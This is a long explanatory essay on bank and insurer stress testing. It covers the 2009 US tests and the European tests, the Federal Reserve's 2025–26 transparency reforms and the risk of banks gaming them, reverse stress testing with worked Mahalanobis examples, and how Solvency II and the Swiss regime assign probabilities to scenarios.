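Supervisors first prescribed a recession worse than most forecasters expected. In this scenario, output would fall by 3.3% and house prices by 22% in 2009, while unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010. Each bank then used its own models to estimate its losses and revenue over the two years. Supervisors compared these estimates with independent benchmarks and set their own figures, projecting combined losses of about $600 billion for the nineteen banks.

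The next step was to work out how much capital each bank would have left. For example, a hypothetical bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments after regulators have adjusted them for risk. Its common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, is $35 billion, or 7% of those assets.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Common equity at the start | $35bn (7%) |
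| Losses in the scenario | −$40bn |
| Revenue available to absorb losses | +$20bn |
| Common equity at the end | $15bn (3%) |
| Equity required | $20bn (4%) |
| Shortfall | $5bn |

Ten of the nineteen banks fell short of the required capital. They would have needed $185 billion based on end-of-2008 figures, but supervisors asked for about $75 billion after counting what the banks had earned and raised since. Bank of America needed the most, $33.9 billion.

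In May 2009 the Federal Reserve published the results for each bank, although supervisors normally keep such findings secret. Naming ten weak banks could easily have started a panic, but the Treasury had promised to invest in any bank that couldn't raise the capital it needed from private investors. Only one of the ten, the car-loan company GMAC, took government money to cover its shortfall. The Treasury's terms were fairly unattractive, so the others had good reason to try private investors first.

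The promise of money also made it easier for supervisors to test banks honestly. A supervisor with no money to offer has a reason to prescribe a mild recession, because finding a large shortfall might cause the collapse that the test was meant to prevent.

The scenario was not especially severe. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, worse than the test had assumed for that year, though 2010 turned out better than the scenario. Confidence in the banks nevertheless recovered. Tarullo says the results coincided with an improvement in market sentiment and reinforced it, so it is hard to tell how much the test itself contributed.

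### Europe's banks pass

In July 2010, European supervisors tested 91 banks and found seven short of capital, by only €3.5 billion in total. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later, Ireland had to ask the European Union and the International Monetary Fund for a rescue, largely because of the cost of supporting its banks.

The next test, in July 2011, covered 90 banks, and eight fell short of the required capital by a total of €2.5 billion. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia had a capital ratio of 10.4% after the prescribed recession, more than twice the pass mark of 5%. That October, the governments of Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue it.

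The scenarios left out much of what investors feared. The 2010 test counted losses on government bonds that banks held for trading, but not on the much larger amount they planned to hold to maturity. Neither test assumed that a European government would default. Dexia also relied heavily on short-term borrowing, and a capital test doesn't show whether lenders will renew those loans.

European supervisors also had no common fund for recapitalizing weak banks. Each government had to support its own banks, and investors already doubted some of the governments. Ireland's experience suggests that the lack of money mattered, though it doesn't prove that supervisors chose mild scenarios on purpose. In March 2011, the Central Bank of Ireland ran a much tougher test and told four banks to raise €24 billion, more than half of it for Allied Irish Banks, which had passed the European test eight months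 earlier. By then the international rescue had set aside up to €35 billion for Irish banks, so the central bank could publish a very large shortfall without raising doubts about who would pay.

The European tests were still useful in one way, because in 2011 supervisors published thousands of figures on each bank, including its holdings of each country's government bonds. Analysts who thought Greece would default could therefore work out the losses themselves.

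### How the American test sets capital

The Federal Reserve had called the 2009 test a one-off, but in 2010 Congress made it annual for large banks. At first, the Federal Reserve used the results to decide whether to object to a bank's plans for dividends and share buybacks. From 2014, it stopped letting banks assume that they would cope with the recession by cutting lending. A bank with $6 billion of capital and $100 billion of loans can raise its ratio of capital to loans from 6% to 7.5% by cutting its loans to $80 billion. That would be sensible for one bank, but if they all did it in a recession, companies and households would struggle to borrow.

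Since 2020, the test result has directly helped set each bank's capital requirement through a "stress capital buffer". The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) defines the buffer as the fall in the bank's capital ratio from its starting level to its lowest point in the scenario, plus a year of planned dividends. The minimum buffer is 2.5%.

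Suppose a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 8.5% and its dividends equal 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is 3.5% plus 0.5%, or 4%. The buffer is added to a minimum of 4.5%, so the bank must have 8.5% to avoid restrictions on dividends and bonuses. If it started with 8.5%, suffered the same fall and paid the same dividends, it would still have the minimum of 4.5%. The most important banks must also meet a surcharge.

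Under this formula, the prescribed recession strongly affects how much capital a bank needs. If the bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, a scenario that lowers its capital ratio by one more percentage point adds $5 billion to its requirement. Banks would rather lend that money or return it to shareholders, and they particularly dislike large changes in the requirement from year to year.

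The Federal Reserve says the banks it tests have more than doubled their common equity ratios since 2009 and added over $1 trillion of capital. But Congress and regulators tightened several other capital rules in the same period, so the increase isn't due to the tests alone.

### One recession and Silicon Valley Bank

Since 2018, the law has required only two scenarios a year, and one of them is a baseline in which nothing especially bad happens. In practice, a bank's buffer depends on a single severe recession, though banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock. The Federal Reserve designs the recession by choosing a path for unemployment and making the other figures broadly consistent with it. It uses American recessions since the Second World War as a guide, and in those interest rates usually fell.

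Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023 after interest rates rose. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when rates go up. As a rough illustration, $90 billion of bonds that lose 6% of their value for each percentage point would lose about $16 billion if rates rose by three points. If rates fell by two points, as they might in a typical recession scenario, the same bonds would gain nearly $11 billion. A test that included only the recession would therefore have shown a gain on the bank's most dangerous investment.

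A scenario with rising rates might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank, though it would have been an obvious improvement. The Federal Reserve was not due to test the bank until 2024. Accounting rules also let banks ignore changes in the market value of bonds they intend to keep, so the losses might not have shown up in its capital ratio. Tarullo lists the failure to use such market information as a weakness of the test. The bank finally collapsed in a run, which a two-year forecast of capital isn't designed to catch. Customers withdrew $42 billion in a day and asked for about $100 billion more the next morning.

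The pandemic had already shown how quickly a scenario can go out of date. In February 2020, the Federal Reserve published one in which unemployment peaked at 10%, and by April actual unemployment was almost 15%. The Federal Reserve added harsher scenarios later that spring. The banks came through the pandemic, though with enormous government support for their borrowers. Tarullo thinks the annual routine discouraged the Federal Reserve from running a new test sooner, even though the system began as an emergency measure.

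Tarullo would ideally like the tests to use several severe scenarios that change more from year to year, but he doubts that the Federal Reserve could keep this up, given pressure from banks and its own preference for routine.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Until recently, the Federal Reserve announced each year's final scenarios by mid-February and only partly described its models. Banks had long wanted more disclosure. Hintze (2026), writing for the Global Association of Risk Professionals, says that a 2024 lawsuit alleging that opaque models produced volatile results spurred the reforms.

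The Federal Reserve announced its main proposal in October 2025 and published it formally in November. Under the proposal, it would publish full documentation of its models every year and take public comments on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. According to a Federal Reserve staff memo (2025), the documentation would generally include each model's equations, variables and coefficients. Coefficients are the numbers that determine, for example, how much a rise in unemployment adds to credit card losses.

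Michelle Bowman, the official in charge of supervision, argued that regulators should not set capital requirements in a way that is "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny" (RegReport, *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency*, 2025). Governor Michael Barr, her predecessor in that job, opposed the package and predicted an "ossified exercise" that would give "illusory comfort" (Barr, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, 2025).

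In February 2026, the board voted to leave every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027, when it could use models that reflected public comments. Barr dissented again and called the freeze an example of the stagnation that the comment process would cause (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*). The 2026 test went ahead but did not affect capital requirements.

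The Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 banks against a hypothetical recession with 10% unemployment, a 30% fall in house prices and a 39% fall in commercial property prices, and all of them passed. Their projected losses totalled $708 billion, including about $200 billion on credit cards, yet their combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points, from 12.8% to 11.2%. This was the smallest fall since the 2020 reform, according to Campbell (2026), *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*.

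The banks did well because they earned more interest in the test, even though projected loan losses were higher than the year before. Interest income rose partly because the banks' recent results were strong and partly because interest rates fell less in the new scenario. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test as higher rate assumptions* (2026) attributes most of the good result to the scenario's interest rates. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 results therefore doesn't show on its own that the banks had become safer.

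On September 30, 2026, the board approved the reforms by six votes to one, with Barr against. The final rules largely matched the proposal, according to 鲍's report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Federal Reserve will take comments every year. It will test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks instead of one, and count the larger loss. From 2028, it will base each buffer on the average of a bank's last two tests. It expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in requirements by about half without materially changing the overall level of capital.

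Averaging alone could account for much of that reduction. If a bank's results are 3%, 5% and 3% in successive years, its buffer would normally rise by two points and then fall by two. With two-year averaging, it is 4% in both the second and third years. If results vary at random around a steady level, averaging two of them halves the typical change from one year to the next. The bank's risks do not change, which is the objection in the title of the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), "Averaging Reduces Capital Requirement Volatility, Not Fragility". Averaging also slows the response to a real change. If a bank takes on riskier loans and its result rises permanently from 3% to 5%, its buffer will be only 4% in the first year.

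### Can banks optimise for the test?

A recession isn't designed to get around banks' defences, but if supervisors publish their model, banks can look for investments on which it underestimates losses. For example, the model might predict losses of 8% on office loans and 4% on warehouse loans when both would really lose 6%, so it would underestimate losses on warehouse loans.

| Bank's loans | Predicted loss | True loss |
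|---|---|---|
| $10bn offices, $10bn warehouses | $1.2bn | $1.2bn |
| $20bn warehouses | $0.8bn | $1.2bn |

The model estimates the first portfolio's loss correctly because its errors cancel out. A bank that knows the coefficients can switch to the second portfolio and reduce its measured loss by $400 million without becoming any safer. Other banks have the same incentive, so they may all end up with too many warehouses.

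Supporters of disclosure can plausibly answer that outsiders will find such errors and the Federal Reserve will correct them. Years earlier, the Federal Reserve said that more detail could make the test more credible, though it noted warnings that banks might reverse-engineer it. But banks are the most motivated readers of the models, and they have an incentive to complain about the 8% and keep quiet about the 4%. Unless academics and public-interest groups do a lot of unpaid checking, the comments will tend to push predicted losses down.

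Secrecy also had drawbacks. A bank that doesn't know why its requirement went up can't easily tell whether it has taken a foolish risk or the Federal Reserve has made a mistake. The test was also somewhat predictable even though the models were secret. In 2016, Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that a bank's projected losses in one year were a good guide to the next year's, so banks could already make reasonable guesses about which loans would have low projected losses.

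Publishing the scenarios early is less dangerous than publishing the models, as long as the Federal Reserve tests banks on balance sheets from before the release. It proposed to use those from the end of September, before it releases the draft scenarios, so that banks could not rearrange their loans for that year's test. Banks do respond to known measurement dates. Economists at the European Central Bank have found that large banks cut back at the end of the year on activities that count towards a different capital surcharge. Publishing the models is more dangerous because they will probably change slowly, and a bank that knows their weak points can exploit them for years.

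Nobody yet knows how much banks will do this, since they haven't had a full cycle under the new rules. Barr is probably right about the direction of the incentive, but the evidence doesn't show that the effect will be large. The slower danger is that a published model goes out of date. This happened to the model that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator published, which became badly outdated. That would have been a problem even if neither company had tried to exploit it.

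One option is to stop using the test to set capital. Tarullo leans "quite reluctantly" towards this, with higher fixed requirements to make up the difference. Barr suggested separating the two in a September 2025 speech, summarised in Orrick's *Fed’s Barr calls for preserving ‘dynamism’ and ‘credibility’ in bank stress testing* (2025). Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, also wants to use the test only as a flexible way to find weaknesses. Supervisors could then try several strange scenarios a year without changing banks' dividends, and banks would have less to gain from gaming the results. Tarullo admits that senior people at both the banks and the Federal Reserve would probably give less attention to a test that didn't affect capital requirements.

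## From 2008: starting with the failure and finding what causes it

A bank that passes a stress test based on a prescribed recession still doesn't know what would ruin it. In a reverse stress test, a firm first defines failure and then looks for events that would cause it.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's financial regulator at the time, proposed in December 2008 to make these tests compulsory. According to Risk.net's report *FSA plans reverse stress tests*, the regulator thought firms were testing themselves against scenarios that were too mild and too short, and paying too little attention to how losses in different parts of the business could happen at the same time. Like Haldane's banker, managers had expected the authorities to step in if things got bad enough.

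Under the new requirement, a mild scenario would not count, because it would not make the firm fail. The FSA accepted that firms could still fail. *FSA Proposed Changes to Reverse Stress Testing*, Finance Train's summary of the proposal, says the regulator wanted a firm in trouble to last long enough for the market to regain confidence, or for someone to take it over or close it down in an orderly way.

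Britain's actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, were unconvinced. The Actuarial Profession's *FSA Consultation Paper 08/24* (2009) called the name misleading and said the FSA had not made a case for including insurers. Many insurers had stopped selling policies and were only paying claims on old ones, and reinsurers were generally still willing to deal with them. The objection was a good one, because a bank can fail within days of losing its lenders' confidence while an insurer may go on paying claims for decades, but the FSA still included most insurers.

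### What a firm has to do

The rule took effect for banks and insurers on 14 December 2010. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which later took over the supervision of banks, keeps the text on its website as *Reverse stress testing* (2010). The rule defines failure as the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm and the firm can no longer do business, which may happen well before its money runs out.

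The definition of failure can change the result. Suppose the invented firm with £150 million in reserve would lose its lenders if the reserve fell below £60 million. The medium attack leaves it with £50 million, so in practice the firm would fail, even though it passed an ordinary test against this attack.

Next, the firm looks for events that would cause the failure. The FSA's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011), a set of answers to firms' questions, advises starting with a wide range of plausible scenarios and keeping only those in which the firm would still fail after its managers had done everything they currently can. If the invented firm could borrow £20 million in an emergency, it would have £70 million after the medium attack, so it would drop that attack from the list and keep the £500 million one. Firms have to consider slow declines as well as sudden shocks, such as the discovery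 of a large internal fraud. A firm can also submit a scenario in which it takes too little risk and loses its customers to competitors that take more.

The firm then judges how likely these scenarios are and decides what to do about them. The FSA did not ask for probabilities and said that firms could rank the scenarios instead. A ranking is enough to decide which one to study first. But the rule also requires a firm to act when the risk of failure is "unacceptably high" given its own appetite for risk. A ranking isn't enough to judge that, because the most likely of five scenarios might have a 1 in 20 or a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening.

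The regulator did not use the results to set capital requirements directly, and said they had no explicit link to the 1-in-200 test that insurers had to pass. A firm therefore did not need to define "unacceptably high" precisely.

### The most plausible way to fail

A bank with good data can replace some of this elimination with a calculation. Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, look for the most probable combination of shocks that would push a bank's capital below a chosen level. They stress that the worst case could be much more severe and much less likely than this combination.

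In a simplified example, a bank loses money when energy prices and its own borrowing costs rise. Let x be how far energy prices are above normal and y how far borrowing costs are above normal, both in standard deviations. Both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5, so when one is two standard deviations above normal, the other is on average one above. The bank loses 3x + 4y billion pounds, and it fails if the loss reaches £18.5 billion.

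Infinitely many combinations add up to 18.5. To compare them, analysts often use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a combination is from normal, allowing for the way the factors usually move together. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula is

d² = (x² − xy + y²) ÷ 0.75

If both factors rise by two standard deviations, the distance is 2.3. If one rises by two and the other falls by two, the distance is 4, because the factors tend to rise and fall together.

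On a graph, combinations at a given distance form an ellipse around normal conditions, and those that only just ruin the bank form a straight line. As the ellipse grows, it first touches the line at the most plausible failure.

At that point, each shock is proportional to its own effect on the loss plus half the other's effect, the half being the correlation. That gives 3 + 2 = 5 for x and 1.5 + 4 = 5.5 for y. Shocks of exactly 5 and 5.5 would cause a loss of 15 + 22 = £37 billion, twice what is needed, so the answer is half of each:

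x = 2.5, y = 2.75

The squared distance is (6.25 − 6.875 + 7.5625) ÷ 0.75 = 9.25, so the distance is about 3.04 standard deviations.

In this model, the chance of a loss of at least £18.5 billion is about 1 in 850 over whatever period the model covers. Hurlin and colleagues also give each scenario a plausibility score, which here would be about 1 in 100. The score is higher because it is the chance of being at least this far from normal in any direction, including directions in which the bank makes money. Treating it as the chance of failure would overstate that chance by a factor of more than eight.

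Many other failures are almost as plausible. For example, x = 2.1 and y = 3.05 would also ruin the bank, at a distance of 3.12. Hurlin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting several scenarios, including any that are very different from the most likely one but nearly as likely.

*Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) describes a related method, which fixes one shock and uses past data to find the most likely values of the other factors. In the paper's example, if energy prices rise by 3.7 standard deviations, the most likely rise in borrowing costs is 1.85 standard deviations, and together they are just enough to ruin the bank. The method is useful when managers are already worried about a particular event.

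### What the correlation decides

Probabilities affect the choice of a point on the line of failures, but not the line itself. This table gives the Mahalanobis distances of three failures under different correlations.

| What causes the failure | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shocks (x = 2.5, y = 2.75) | 3.0 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| Borrowing costs alone (y = 4.625) | 5.3 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
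| Energy prices alone (x = 6.17) | 7.1 | 6.2 | 8.6 |

With a correlation of 0.5 between energy prices and borrowing costs, a failure caused by both shocks together is the most plausible. If the two usually move in opposite directions, as in the last column, a very large rise in borrowing costs alone is the more plausible cause.

Hurlin's group would estimate the correlations from historical data, adjusting for any structural breaks. Analysts can also test the correlations. *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing* (2018) looks for the most damaging correlations within a plausible range. This is a sensible check, but analysts still have to decide how wide the range should be.

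Attackers are a bigger problem because they can cause both shocks at once. Suppose that in the past the two shocks were unrelated, with energy prices rising by at least 2.5 standard deviations in 1 period in 161 and borrowing costs by at least 2.75 in 1 period in 336. The chance of both in the same period would be about 1 in 54,000. But if a hostile government causes every large rise in borrowing costs, and always cuts off gas supplies at the same time, the chance is 1 in 336. The bank could estimate the frequency of each shock correctly and still underestimate the chance of both by a factor of about 160 if it assumed they were unrelated. The reactor pumps that shared a power supply could also fail together, though not by design.

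### The attacker's search

An attacker who wants to ruin the bank also looks for a point on the line of failures, but the cheapest one rather than the most probable. Suppose it costs the attacker £1 million to raise energy prices by one standard deviation and £3 million to do the same to borrowing costs.

The attacker would have to spend £10.75 million to cause both shocks in the first row of the table, about £13.9 million to cause a failure through borrowing costs alone, or £6.2 million to cause one through energy prices alone. The attacker would therefore choose the failure through energy prices alone, which the bank ranked as the least plausible of the three under all three correlations.

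The bank could repeat the attacker's calculation if it knew the attacker's costs, but these are likely to be as secret as the plans. Even without the exact costs, it can see that halving its losses from higher energy prices would make it harder to ruin. The attacker's cheapest option would then cost £12.3 million, twice as much as before.

### The European Central Bank's test of 2026

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, ran a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk in 2026. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the ECB chose this kind of test because such risks are unpredictable. The results are in the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026).

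The ECB told 110 banks to design a geopolitical scenario that would reduce their capital ratios by at least three percentage points. The banks could not assume any new government support. They also had to report how the scenario would affect their liquidity, meaning their ability to make payments when due, and how they would respond.

A loss of three points is bad but isn't failure in the FSA's sense. A bank that started at 15% would still have 12%. The ECB based the figure on past crises. In EU countries whose banks had lost capital in a given year, the median fall was about 2.25 to 2.5 points. (Hurlin's group, who designed their method with this exercise in mind, define the target as a fall of 3% in the ratio itself. That would take the same bank only to 14.55%, a much milder event.)

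Some banks needed implausibly large shocks to lose three points. The ECB pointed out that this could mean either that a bank was safe or that its model was not sensitive enough. In the two-factor example, a model that wrongly halved both effects, to 1.5x + 2y, would put the most plausible failure at 6.1 standard deviations instead of 3.04, making the bank look extremely safe.

The banks were also rather optimistic about cash. Supervisors require them to hold enough liquid assets to cover at least 100% of the net outflows expected in a month of stress. In the banks' own scenarios, median coverage fell only from 186% to 163%. Several banks projected no meaningful strain despite losing so much capital, which is hard to believe after the run on Silicon Valley Bank.

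Many of the banks planned the same remedies. About 59% would suspend or cut dividends, 40% would sell portfolios of assets, and 22% would issue shares. Each plan looked reasonable for one bank, but the ECB warned that the plans might not work if many banks tried them at once. A bank testing itself can easily miss this, because it doesn't see the other banks' plans.

Eighty-six banks listed cyberattacks among the operational disruptions in their scenarios, and 57 put them first. But the ECB did not count operational losses towards the three-point target. The exercise therefore shows that banks expect cyberattacks in a geopolitical crisis, but not whether an attack could ruin a bank.

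### Do firms choose comfortable failures?

Firms have reasons to choose a convenient scenario. A scenario in which a distant war causes the failure may require less of managers than one in which their largest business causes it. The ECB found that some banks' simulations had no clear connection to their most important and vulnerable portfolios. Only about 20% of the banks chose a target above the minimum of three points.

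Pielichata (2026) reported in *Crisis?* that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs, while about a quarter of banks had explicitly included a Middle East conflict that closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil tankers. The others weren't necessarily avoiding a frightening scenario. The ECB had asked for the events most relevant to each bank, not the most likely ones, and a bank that lends mainly to exporters could have good reason to choose tariffs.

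Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, another successor to the FSA, found a different weakness when it reviewed investment firms in 2023. According to PwC's *FCA identifies further IFPR failings*, the regulator found that firms made too little use of reverse stress scenarios to check whether their planned points for intervening were credible. A firm might plan to act when its reserve falls to £70 million without checking whether its lenders would already have left.

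Serious weaknesses in a bank's work could affect its binding capital requirement in the ECB's exercise. But choosing a milder scenario would not directly have saved the bank any capital, because the ECB did not use the size of the losses to adjust its capital guidance. The evidence therefore points at least as much to weak models and incomplete plans as to deliberate gaming.

Even when a bank runs a reverse stress test honestly, the results don't show how much it should spend on avoiding the failures it finds. Grünbichler (2026), in *The ECB’s geopolitical stress test needs a price*, argues that only a market can establish what insurance against geopolitical losses should cost, and that no such market exists. A bank can still work out the break-even probability for a particular measure, such as cutting its exposure to energy prices.

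## From 1999: the probability inside a scenario, stated or unstated

A stress test shows what a bank would lose in a disaster, but not whether the disaster is likely enough to worry about. In *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing* (1999), Jeremy Berkowitz, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, called this a "statistical purgatory". He pointed out that a scenario could bankrupt a company and still be too unlikely to matter. He had heard that some firms ignored their stress tests for this reason.

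Berkowitz proposed putting the scenarios into the value-at-risk models that banks already used. A bank that gave a market crash a 2% chance would simulate the markets thousands of times, using ordinary price movements in 98% of the runs and the crash in the other 2%. It would then calculate its losses in every run to produce a single forecast that covered both. It could add more scenarios, each with its own probability, and raise the probability of a crash after recent bad news. Berkowitz admitted that someone would have to choose the 2%, and that the choice might be a matter of opinion, but he thought managers should commit to a number anyway.

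He also argued that a bank could check a single forecast against its actual results. That works for ordinary losses, but a scenario with a 0.2% chance each year happens only once every 500 years on average, so the bank's records can't show whether 0.2% was right.

Berkowitz went too far in claiming that nobody can act on a stress test without probabilities. If a firm finds that its backups share a power supply with its main computers, it can separate them for a few thousand pounds without asking how likely an attack is, because almost any estimate would justify such a cheap fix. His argument is much stronger for expensive decisions, such as how much capital to hold, but even there a probability adds information only if someone has grounds for it. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Stress Tests* (2005) recommended the tests because they cover unlikely events that models don't readily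 capture.

### Building a probability from its parts

In *How to Escape the Statistical Purgatory of Stress Testing* (2015), Riccardo Rebonato, who worked at Oxford and the investment firm PIMCO, offered a way to find those grounds. People find it easier to judge how likely an effect is when they know its cause. Rebonato observed that most people would struggle to say how likely they are to end up in hospital tomorrow, but could safely guess that the chance would be 40–60% if a car hit them.

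Rebonato therefore draws a scenario as a Bayesian net, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In his simplest example, rain or a garden sprinkler can make a path wet, and a wet path can make John slip. If the path is wet, John's chance of slipping is the same whichever of the two wetted it, so the analyst can estimate that chance without considering every combination of rain and sprinkler.

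The same approach works for an attack on a company. The numbers here are invented.

| Question | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Will a capable group attack this year? | 2% | 1–4% |
| If it does, will it get deep into the network? | 30% | 20–40% |
| If it gets in, will the backups fail too? | 50% | 35–65% |
| All three | 0.3% | 0.07–1.04% |

The last row is the product of the numbers above it. The highest result is about fifteen times the lowest, which is roughly the precision Rebonato promises. He wants an answer of the right order of magnitude, so that managers can decide whether to worry.

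He also recommends varying each input to see which ones matter, and says that only a handful do in a realistic net. In this example, the chance of an attack matters most. Raising it from 1% to 4%, with the other two inputs at their best guesses, raises the result from 0.15% to 0.6%. Varying the chance that the attackers get in moves the result only from 0.2% to 0.4%.

The method helps least with this first number. Even if Rebonato knew what would happen after a car hit someone, he would need accident statistics to estimate how often cars hit people. The firm has no comparable statistics on attackers' decisions. It can improve the other two numbers more easily, by hiring people to break into its network and by testing its backups.

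### Once in 200 years

European law requires insurers to put a probability on their losses. Under Solvency II, the European Union's capital rules since 2016, an insurer must hold enough capital to cover its value-at-risk at a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. The UK government has said the aim is to ensure that "ruin occurs no more often than once in every 200 cases".

*Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, a legal text on the website of EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, applies this standard to "all quantifiable risks". Read literally, that phrase excludes an attack whose likelihood nobody can quantify, which has the same effect on the capital figure as giving the attack a probability of zero.

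If an insurer's loss in a stress test exceeds its capital model's 1-in-200 figure, either the model is wrong or the scenario is rarer than 1 in 200. Georgescu and Sales (2015), who worked on insurance at the Bank of England, used Rebonato's approach to tell which in *Bringing together stress testing and capital models*. Their scenario combined a jump in companies' borrowing costs, a stock market crash and a fall in property prices, each of a size expected once in ten years. If the three were unrelated, they would coincide once in 1,000 years. With the correlations in the standard Solvency II formula, the chance is 2.7%, or about once in 37 years.

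So if this scenario cost an insurer more than its 1-in-200 loss, the model would be inconsistent. Managers could also question the inputs without understanding correlations. For example, the calculation gives property a roughly 50% chance of crashing when shares do, and Georgescu and Sales imagine a manager objecting that two of the last three share crashes brought large falls in property prices. But because the 2.7% comes from the model's assumptions, the check can find inconsistencies in the model without showing that the model is accurate.

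No such correlations are available for terrorism. Suppose an insurer uses a model that leaves out terrorism and estimates its 1-in-200 loss at £80 million. The insurer then adds one attack, which would cost £200 million on top of the year's other losses.

If the attack has a 0.2% chance each year, the required capital hardly changes. The standard allows a 0.5% chance of ruin, and the attack uses up 0.2 points of that. This leaves 0.3 points for ordinary losses, so the insurer needs enough capital to cover the model's 1-in-333 loss. That is about £85 million if ordinary losses tail off like a bell curve. If the attack has a 0.6% chance, it uses up more than the whole allowance, so the insurer needs enough capital to survive it, which is at least £200 million.

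The two figures amount to once in 500 years and once in 167 years, and a few decades without an attack would barely favour either. The insurer would need nearly 750 years without an attack before the evidence favoured the lower rate by 20 to 1, and the potential attackers are unlikely to stay the same for that long. Intelligence about a particular group might help for a while. Without it, an honest expert could support either figure, and the insurer has a financial incentive of about £120 million to prefer 0.2%.

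### The Swiss solution

The Swiss regulator dealt with this incentive by setting the probabilities itself. The Federal Office of Private Insurance's *Technical document on the Swiss Solvency Test* (2006) prescribed a list of scenarios and assigned most of them an annual probability. It gave a pandemic 1%, global deflation 0.1%, and nine other scenarios 0.5% each, including a terrorist attack, an explosion at a chemical plant and a bus crash on a company outing.

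Nine such different events are probably not equally likely, so the 0.5% looks like a convention. The terrorism scenario was particularly rough. An insurer had to pick the other scenario that terrorists were most likely to trigger and use its cost again. An insurer that chose the chemical plant would count the explosion twice, once as an accident and once as an attack, with a combined chance of 1%.

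The office combined the scenarios with the insurer's ordinary model much as Berkowitz did. If a scenario cost 100 million francs, the office assumed that every possible result for the year would be 100 million francs worse, then weighted those results by the scenario's probability. To keep the calculation simple, it assumed that no two scenarios would occur in the same year. That is reasonable for a bus crash and a pandemic, but less so for an attack and a financial crisis, because attackers might wait for a crisis.

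The Swiss test also differs in using expected shortfall, the average of all losses beyond a point on the curve, instead of value-at-risk. *Swiss Solvency Test (SST)* (2016), a circular from the office's successor, FINMA, normally averages the worst 1% of outcomes. The table applies both measures to the £200 million attack. It again assumes that ordinary losses tail off like a bell curve, and it leaves out the other parts of each country's capital rules.

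| Yearly chance of the attack | 1-in-200 loss | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | £80m | £82m |
| 0.2% | £85m | £112m |
| 0.4% | £94m | £141m |
| 0.49% | £111m | £154m |
| 0.6% | £206m | £170m |

In the middle column, a tiny change in the estimate around 0.5% nearly doubles the requirement. The right-hand column rises by about £15 million for every tenth of a percentage point, so an error in the estimate causes a roughly proportionate error in the result. This makes expected shortfall the better measure for events of this kind, although it doesn't help anyone choose between £112 million and £170 million.

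A regulator that prescribes the probability at least makes all insurers use the same one. It is in effect deciding how much they should hold in capital against terrorism, and it could reasonably say so without claiming to have measured the chance of an attack. Under its 2024 circular, FINMA can still order an insurer to add scenarios to its model.

### What does "plausible" mean?

Most regulators prescribe scenarios without giving their probability. The usual standard is "severe but plausible", a phrase that Pantos takes from a finance textbook. It has the same weakness that Farmer found in "credible" nuclear accidents, because it doesn't specify how likely a scenario must be to count.

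*Evaluation of Scenarios* (2006), draft guidance from the Swiss office FOPI, asked for scenarios that were "unlikely but not too unlikely" and put their yearly chance between 0.1% and 2%. This wide range excludes both a bad year expected once a decade and an asteroid expected once in a million years.

Without such a range, people who agree on a word may mean different probabilities by it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, later asked his colleagues, who had all approved that wording, what odds they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

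Lloyd's of London requires its syndicates to report their losses from a set list of disasters. In its 2026 text on cyber scenarios, it reserves the right to test losses "without commenting on their likelihood", yet it justifies some of its assumptions by their effect on the scenario's return period. Judging likelihood may be unavoidable. For example, the writer of a scenario about a computer worm must decide whether the worm also destroys the victims' backups, which would make the losses much worse and the event much rarer. A writer who leaves this out because the result would be too far-fetched has judged its likelihood, even without giving a number.

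Lloyd's has a fair reason for not publishing a probability. It wants to know whether syndicates could pay, and they might use a low probability as an excuse to take the exercise less seriously. But syndicates can't challenge a judgment they can't see. If they expected the worm once in 50 years and Lloyd's expected it once in 1,000, neither would learn that they disagreed.

Lloyd's does give probabilities for the scenarios it publishes as research with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, which are separate from the compulsory ones. In one of them, Lloyd's estimated that a major cyberattack could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion. Each scenario has a probability for the next five years, and multiplying this by the loss gives an expected loss. If the cyberattack's probability were 3%, an invented figure, its expected loss would be $105 billion. The glossary's other name for expected loss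 is "average annual loss", but the $105 billion covers five years, so the annual figure would be about $21 billion.

### The reasonable worst case

The British government has used a similar idea for emergencies of all kinds. It keeps a classified assessment of the risks to the country and has published a shorter version, the National Risk Register, since 2008. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible version after they exclude highly unlikely ones. Hospitals, councils and the emergency services plan for that case.

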